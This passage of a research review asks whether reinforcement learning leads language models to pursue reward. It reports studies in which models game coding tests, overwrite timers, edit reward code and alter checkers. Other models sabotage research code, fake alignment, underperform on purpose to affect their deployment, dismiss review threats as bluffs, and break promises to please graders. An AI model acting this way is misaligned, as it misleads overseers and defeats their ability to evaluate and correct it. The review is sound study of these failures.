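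Xu and colleagues say in their abstract that they "provide causal evidence", but later describe the interventions as "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence". One reason they give is that some of the selected neurons may have unusually large activity, so that setting them to zero disrupts everything downstream. The other is that a probe trained on a different batch of answers might select different neurons. They checked several known kinds of outsized neuron in layer 2, and the most damaging kind reduced accuracy to 65.8 per cent, well short of the drop to 37.0. This makes large activity less likely to be the whole explanation in layer 2, but they didn't report the same check for layer 5, where accuracy fell most.

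Reinforcement learning may not have created these neurons either. Xu and colleagues compared a base model, before any reinforcement learning, with two models that other groups had trained from it by reward. Their overlap figures imply that about 44 per cent of the base model's top value neurons were also top value neurons in each trained model. Chance would give about 1 per cent. The two trained models shared about 38 per cent with each other.

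### Does predicting success amount to evaluating it?

Value neurons could encode an accurate forecast without encoding a preference, just as a bookmaker who gives a team a 70 per cent chance of winning may not care whether it wins.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, distinguish descriptive representations from evaluative ones, which represent how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing ice cream as cold is descriptive, and representing it as good is evaluative. They propose three tests for whether a representation is evaluative:

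1. Researchers can use it to predict the model's preferences, even in unfamiliar tasks and situations.
2. It shifts when those preferences shift.
3. Altering it alters the model's choices.

Researchers had the language model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, gave each task a score based on these choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87. In a second test, they told the model to play an evil character. The probe had rated harmful tasks 4.5 points below harmless ones, but now rated them 1.2 points above. The ratings of a comparison probe that read only a representation of the text didn't reverse. In a third test, they added the probe's pattern to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. The model chose a given task between about 1 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the direction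 and strength of the change. Random patterns had no effect.

This is good evidence that the model uses a value in choosing. But the same pattern separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference, such as whatever the model tends to endorse.

The value neurons have not passed the second or third test, and silencing them does not show that they would. For the second, a researcher could ask a model to give wrong answers on purpose and see whether the neurons track correctness or the model's current aim. For the third, the researcher could raise the estimate for one of two problems and see whether the model picks that problem.

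Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, makes a similar demand. A state that evaluates something should motivate a response that treats it as good or bad, such as pursuing or avoiding it. If past conditioning makes someone turn left at a junction, the turn doesn't imply any view of the junction. By this standard, the negative activity in the Sokoban network does better than the value neurons, because it concerns a possible route and makes the network avoid that route. (Butlin's subject is experiences that feel good or bad, which also require consciousness. The Sokoban studies provide no evidence about that.)

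*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* tests more directly what reward does to representations of this kind. The researchers trained several language models in a maze designed to have no good or bad associations, and extracted one pattern of activity for rewarded runs and another for punished runs. They then added these patterns while the models did unrelated tasks. The punishment pattern produced refusals, uncertainty, negative self-reports and excessive backtracking, and the reward pattern had the opposite effects. These effects also appeared in models that had never trained in the maze, and they largely persisted when supervised training replaced reward. The researchers conclude that the models already had an estimate of how well things were going for them, and that training with reward made use of it.

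Even a value that controls choices may fall short of a desire. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment that attached outcomes to four kinds of task, including writing an essay. The outcomes came from either the top or bottom third of a model's preferences, as measured by paired choices. No model reliably produced better work on any task when it preferred the outcome. A person who wanted a charity to receive a prize would probably try harder on an essay that could win it. But the result is weaker evidence that the models lack desires if they were already doing their best.

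### Learning inside a frozen network

Earlier work by Jane Wang and colleagues, in 2018, drew attention to evaluations that a network might develop for itself. They trained a recurrent network, which has a memory, to solve reward tasks, and included its past actions and rewards among its inputs. They then froze its parameters, so any further learning had to happen in the network's activity, as in the example of the network that detects when two buttons have swapped payoffs.

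One task had two stages. Suppose the left button usually leads to room 1 and the right button to room 2, but this time the left button leads to room 2, where there is a reward. A learner that strengthens whatever it just did will press left again, while one that uses a model of where the buttons usually lead will press right, because that is the better way back to room 2. The frozen network behaved like the second learner, although its designers had trained it with a model-free method that, as in the Sokoban study, used a critic.

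Behaviour alone couldn't show whether the network had represented the rooms and their values or picked up a rule such as "after an unusual result, do the opposite". Later researchers have examined networks' internal activity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) studied the language model Llama 3 70B as it solved reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. They found temporal-difference learning in the model's activity, which means that it computes differences between successive predictions of reward, as the pole balancer's critic did.

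Butlin points to a related method, algorithm distillation, in which a network receives a record of past actions and rewards and uses it to adjust its next actions. These systems are another exception to Ringer's observation that models don't get reward.

### What this does to the argument from selection

These findings do not undermine the sufficiency argument, which concerns only what learning needs, but they refute the stronger claim that a policy shaped by selection does not evaluate outcomes. An update rule shaped the Sokoban player without evaluating routes itself, yet the trained player rejects a blocked route before taking a step along it, and can do so with its parameters frozen. It can therefore be true both that training selected this behaviour and that the network assessed the route.

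The language models' estimates of success and of how things are going seem to predate training by reward. Finding an evaluation in a trained model therefore doesn't show that training by reward produced it, or that the evaluation is about reward. The Sokoban-playing network, for example, sorts routes by whether they join a box to a target, which it can do without representing the score used in its training.

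## Whether language models come to pursue reward

A language model learns from text that describes reward, graders and AI training before anyone trains it with rewards. It could therefore aim for a high score in a way that the CoinRun agent could not. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether any model does this.

Explanations of a model's behaviour make different predictions only when earning reward and doing the task require different actions. Suppose a user asks a coding model for a function that sorts lists, and a program scores the function with a few tests. The table compares a model that pursues reward, a model that acts on habits strengthened by past rewards, and a model that wants the function to work.

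| Situation | Pursues reward | Reinforced habits | Wants a working function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are thorough | Sorts properly | Sorts properly | Sorts properly |
| The tests check only three known lists | Writes in the three answers, if that is easier | Writes in the answers, if training rewarded this | Sorts properly |
| The model learns that an empty file now gets full marks | Submits an empty file | Does whatever it did before | Sorts properly |

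### Gaming a test and pursuing reward

As reports of models cheating on coding tests multiplied, people asked Turner whether the 2022 essay had been wrong. Turner replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model meets the literal requirements of a scored task in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as writing the expected answers into its code. In reward optimisation, the model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. Turner thinks nearly all the cheating seen in language models is specification gaming.

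Gaming is weak evidence that a model pursues reward, because a habit can also produce it. If writing in the answers earned reward during training, the update rule made that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model was trying to get reward.

It isn't always clear whether a model is pursuing reward or gaming a measurement. One reader of Turner's essay recalled a model that was told to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. Another suggested placing such cases on a causal chain that runs from the model's actions, through what the scorer observes, to the reward. On this view, the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, and the model has gamed a measurement. A third reader thought that OpenAI's model o3 "wants" to solve the task, because it tries new tricks that training never rewarded. This behaviour is more flexible than a habit,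 but it doesn't require any interest in the reward number.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), by the blogger nostalgebraist, separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" by how they respond to new evidence, a test that doesn't depend on where the scorer begins. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has verbal habits that probably once earned high scores from an automated judge. If a user explains that these habits are annoying, the model will agree and even explain why, but it keeps using them. A model that was trying to please the user would stop. Breaking into a computer system, by contrast, usually involves trying one method, seeing why it failed and choosing another, which no fixed reflex could do.

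### Early experiments on cheating

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, first by flattery and finally by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It rarely did so. Anthropic reported 45 cases in 32,768 trials, while Turner's essay gives 8 in 33,000.

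Turner counts the low rate as support for the 2022 prediction, and it does fit. But training had never rewarded the model for editing its reward, so even a few cases show that a model can go from milder kinds of gaming to a more serious one. Turner also acknowledges that the experiment tested only tampering. A model could choose every action for the reward it expected without editing the reward function.

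In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reward on real coding tasks that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and sabotage research code. Training seems to have strengthened a general tendency to act like a badly behaved AI. A narrow habit of cheating on tests or a desire for reward would not predict this wider misbehaviour, since helping a malicious user earned no reward. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

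### The same score under different instructions

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied this effect of instructions more closely in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small model to copy solutions to coding problems. Every solution was a cheat, with the answer to the one visible test written into the code. In some runs, they added an instruction to each problem asking for code that passed only that test. After training, they gave the model new problems without the instruction.

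The models that had trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more problems properly. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the model had before training, although they had trained only on examples of cheating. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the wording between training and testing.

The factor of 1 − p in the policy-gradient formula suggests why this might work. The same factor appears when a model learns by copying examples. Suppose that an instruction to cheat raises the probability of a cheating answer from 0.05 to 0.90:

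| Training prompt | Probability of cheating, p | Size of the update, in proportion to 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problem | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Problem plus instruction to cheat | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Training has little left to change if the model already cheats when asked. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four experiments. But this explanation is incomplete, because the instructions also protected the small coding model, even though none of them made it cheat before training.

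That model learned by copying, so its training involved no reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the idea on models trained with reward, using puzzles in which a model has to combine numbers to reach a target. The model could also alter the checking program so that it approved any answer. During training, every prompt described this loophole, and two models used it almost every time. When the researchers removed the description, the models almost never cheated. A model that had learned to pursue reward, and remembered how to get it, would have kept using the loophole. These models seem instead to have learned to use it when a prompt mentioned it.

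The protection has limits. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on code with security flaws while telling them they were malicious assistants. The models behaved well by default, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back, and "You write secure code" did so to some extent. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also found bad behaviour under harmless system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. So the training instruction affects when a behaviour appears, but the model may still have learned it.

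According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train Claude models, but it only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning. One study cited in the paper attributes part of the effect to using any fixed prompt during training, which partly conflicts with Wichers and colleagues' result for unrelated instructions.

Changing a model's beliefs beforehand seems to work less well than changing its instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarded it for solving 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect, so that it could pass them only by cheating. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. If this misbehaviour came from the model's opinion that it was doing wrong, changing that opinion should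 have prevented it. But as the title suggests, the documents may have changed what the model would say about cheating without giving it an opinion that affected its behaviour.

### What Turner concedes and still maintains

For language models, Turner no longer endorses the 2022 argument that a system early in training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, gives it the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it can have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner gives two other reasons for now considering reward optimisation more likely than Turner did in 2022. Models may pick up from their training text the idea that clever AIs always pursue reward, and then behave that way. Giving a model whatever priorities one chooses has also proved easier than Turner expected, and reward could be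 one of those priorities.

Turner still maintains that a reinforcement learner does not pursue reward by definition, and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. The prediction that training will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser also stands. Turner would accept that it had failed if a credible published result met three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, the system prefers more reward without completing the task to completing the task without more reward, over 70 per cent of the time and in varied tasks.
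2. This came from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns them.

A separate prediction is that the behaviour would come from stories about AI. To refute this, researchers would also have to show that the behaviour had another cause, perhaps by reproducing it in a model that had never trained on text about AI.

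### Reasoning about graders during training

The most detailed evidence comes from saved versions, or checkpoints, of o3 that had been trained for ability but not yet for safety. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) read the reasoning that these checkpoints wrote before answering and looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task.

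Metagaming increased over this period in tests of both ability and behaviour. In the behavioural tests, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in a test of its alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also occurred in a task where the length of the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant. In another task, the rate of bad behaviour ended about where it started, so more reasoning about oversight did not always change what the model did.

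*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a follow-up post, sets an instruction against a reward. The user asks for an even number, but a block of data attached to the request indicates that the grader rewards odd ones. The late checkpoint followed the grader more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. The researchers tried several ways of explaining this away:

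- They renamed the reward field, in case the model was following any conspicuous hint, and concluded that this did not account for its choices.
- They reworded the instructions. The rates changed, but the late checkpoint still followed the grader most often.
- They wrote the hint in a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. The model decoded it by reasoning and then used it.
- They told the model that following the hint was not what they wanted, and in another version that people would review its reasoning if it did. It still sometimes followed the hint, and in some cases decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

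This is much better evidence that a model pursues reward than cheating on a coding test is, because the model gives up the task it was asked to do. The task is artificial, though, and it may be unclear which of two conflicting signals expressed what the user wanted.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that didn't depend on what a model wrote about its reasons. They defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

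Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, during a task it could not finish without that tool.

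| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents had to give graders and users opposite preferences, because a model that learned only what graders like might do it for the sake of users. Researchers saw a similar effect in a preliminary experiment. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law.

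This is close to a devaluation test for a language model. The researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader outside the task, much as Adams and Dickinson changed the food's value to their rats away from the lever. Both copies would have kept a fixed habit of breaking promises. The late checkpoint instead combined new information with an existing tendency, which comes close to meeting the stricter definition of an attitude.

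Højmark and colleagues tested whether late checkpoints simply defer more to any authority. They used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four authorities against one another in pairs. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the others. The researchers also found that neither longer reasoning nor a better ability to absorb documents adequately explained the later checkpoints' results.

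The method gave mostly correct answers when the researchers knew what to expect. They trained three models to please the grader, users and leadership respectively, and the method generally identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the one trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained by reward on coding tasks, both of which had learned to alter the tests. In one comparison, siding with the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the training had apparently taught these models something more general than how to alter them.

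The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run, before safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks. It isn't evidence that the released o3 behaves the same way.

Højmark and colleagues also summarise Anthropic's findings about its models' internals. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that it was aware of a grader, without mentioning one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found a representation of the grader. Suppressing it while the model ran changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This representation seems to have helped the model get reward, whereas the value neurons are known mainly for the damage caused by silencing them.

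### What "to get higher reward" might mean

A model's written reasoning sometimes includes statements like "to get higher reward, I should do X". Turner points out that this could be shorthand for doing well or an imitation of how AIs talk, or the model could be pursuing reward, either as a means to some other end or as a final aim.

The o3 checkpoint used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so some of its statements may be shorthand, much as a student who says "I need more marks here" may only mean that the answer should be better. But shorthand alone would not explain why the model didn't give the user the even number they asked for when the grader rewarded an odd one.

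Imitation is harder to rule out. A model that has only copied the phrase should use it about as often before training by reward as after, and its actions shouldn't depend on what a particular grader rewards. The o3 results count against both predictions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that the model increasingly used odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was overseeing it. These words seem unlikely to have been copied from stories about AI. Still, training may have strengthened a pattern that began as imitation, which is why Turner makes a separate prediction about text on AI.

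If a model pursues reward only as a means to some other end, it should give up reward that no longer serves that end. In one test, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tells a model that a high score will prevent its deployment. Over the course of its training, o3 talked more about being evaluated in this version of the test, but not in a version where a low score would prevent deployment. The released o3 deliberately did badly in some cases, at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or abilities. This suggests that it was pursuing something beyond the immediate score, although a model might also do badly because it thinks the grader wants it to.

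Researchers could try to identify a model's final aim with Redwood Research's honest test, which truthfully offers reward for something useless. But the o3 checkpoint reasoned at such length about what its testers wanted it to think that its answer could be interpreted in almost any way. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one reader argued that a schemer would not give itself away by following such an obvious hint. Someone replied that companies rarely retrain a model over this much misbehaviour, so a schemer would have little to lose. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish a final aim from a means.

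A model's written reasons can also be missing or misleading. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of samples but acted to please them in 39 to 42 per cent. One model appeared loyal when it sided with users, but its reasoning showed that it did so because it thought graders would reward that. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) handles such cases by marking separately whether a model mentions a grader, gives the grader as a reason for its answer, and suspects a test.

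If a model aims at reward, it may do so only in some situations. The testing organisation METR recorded more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. Nostalgebraist, who used the same model almost daily, hardly ever saw it cheat and suggests that models behave differently when a task looks as if it will be graded. A researcher who had worked on the o3 studies replied that many users see models cheat in everyday coding, but agreed that context probably matters. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task.

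None of these o3 results meets all of Turner's conditions. A model that breaks a promise to finish its work is still completing the task, and one that picks an odd number to please a grader has not interfered with the reward signal. The third condition is open to criticism, however, since Turner's own definition of reward optimisation includes choosing actions because they bring reward, even without tampering. A model that handed in an empty file whenever that earned full marks would fit the definition but would not count against Turner's prediction.
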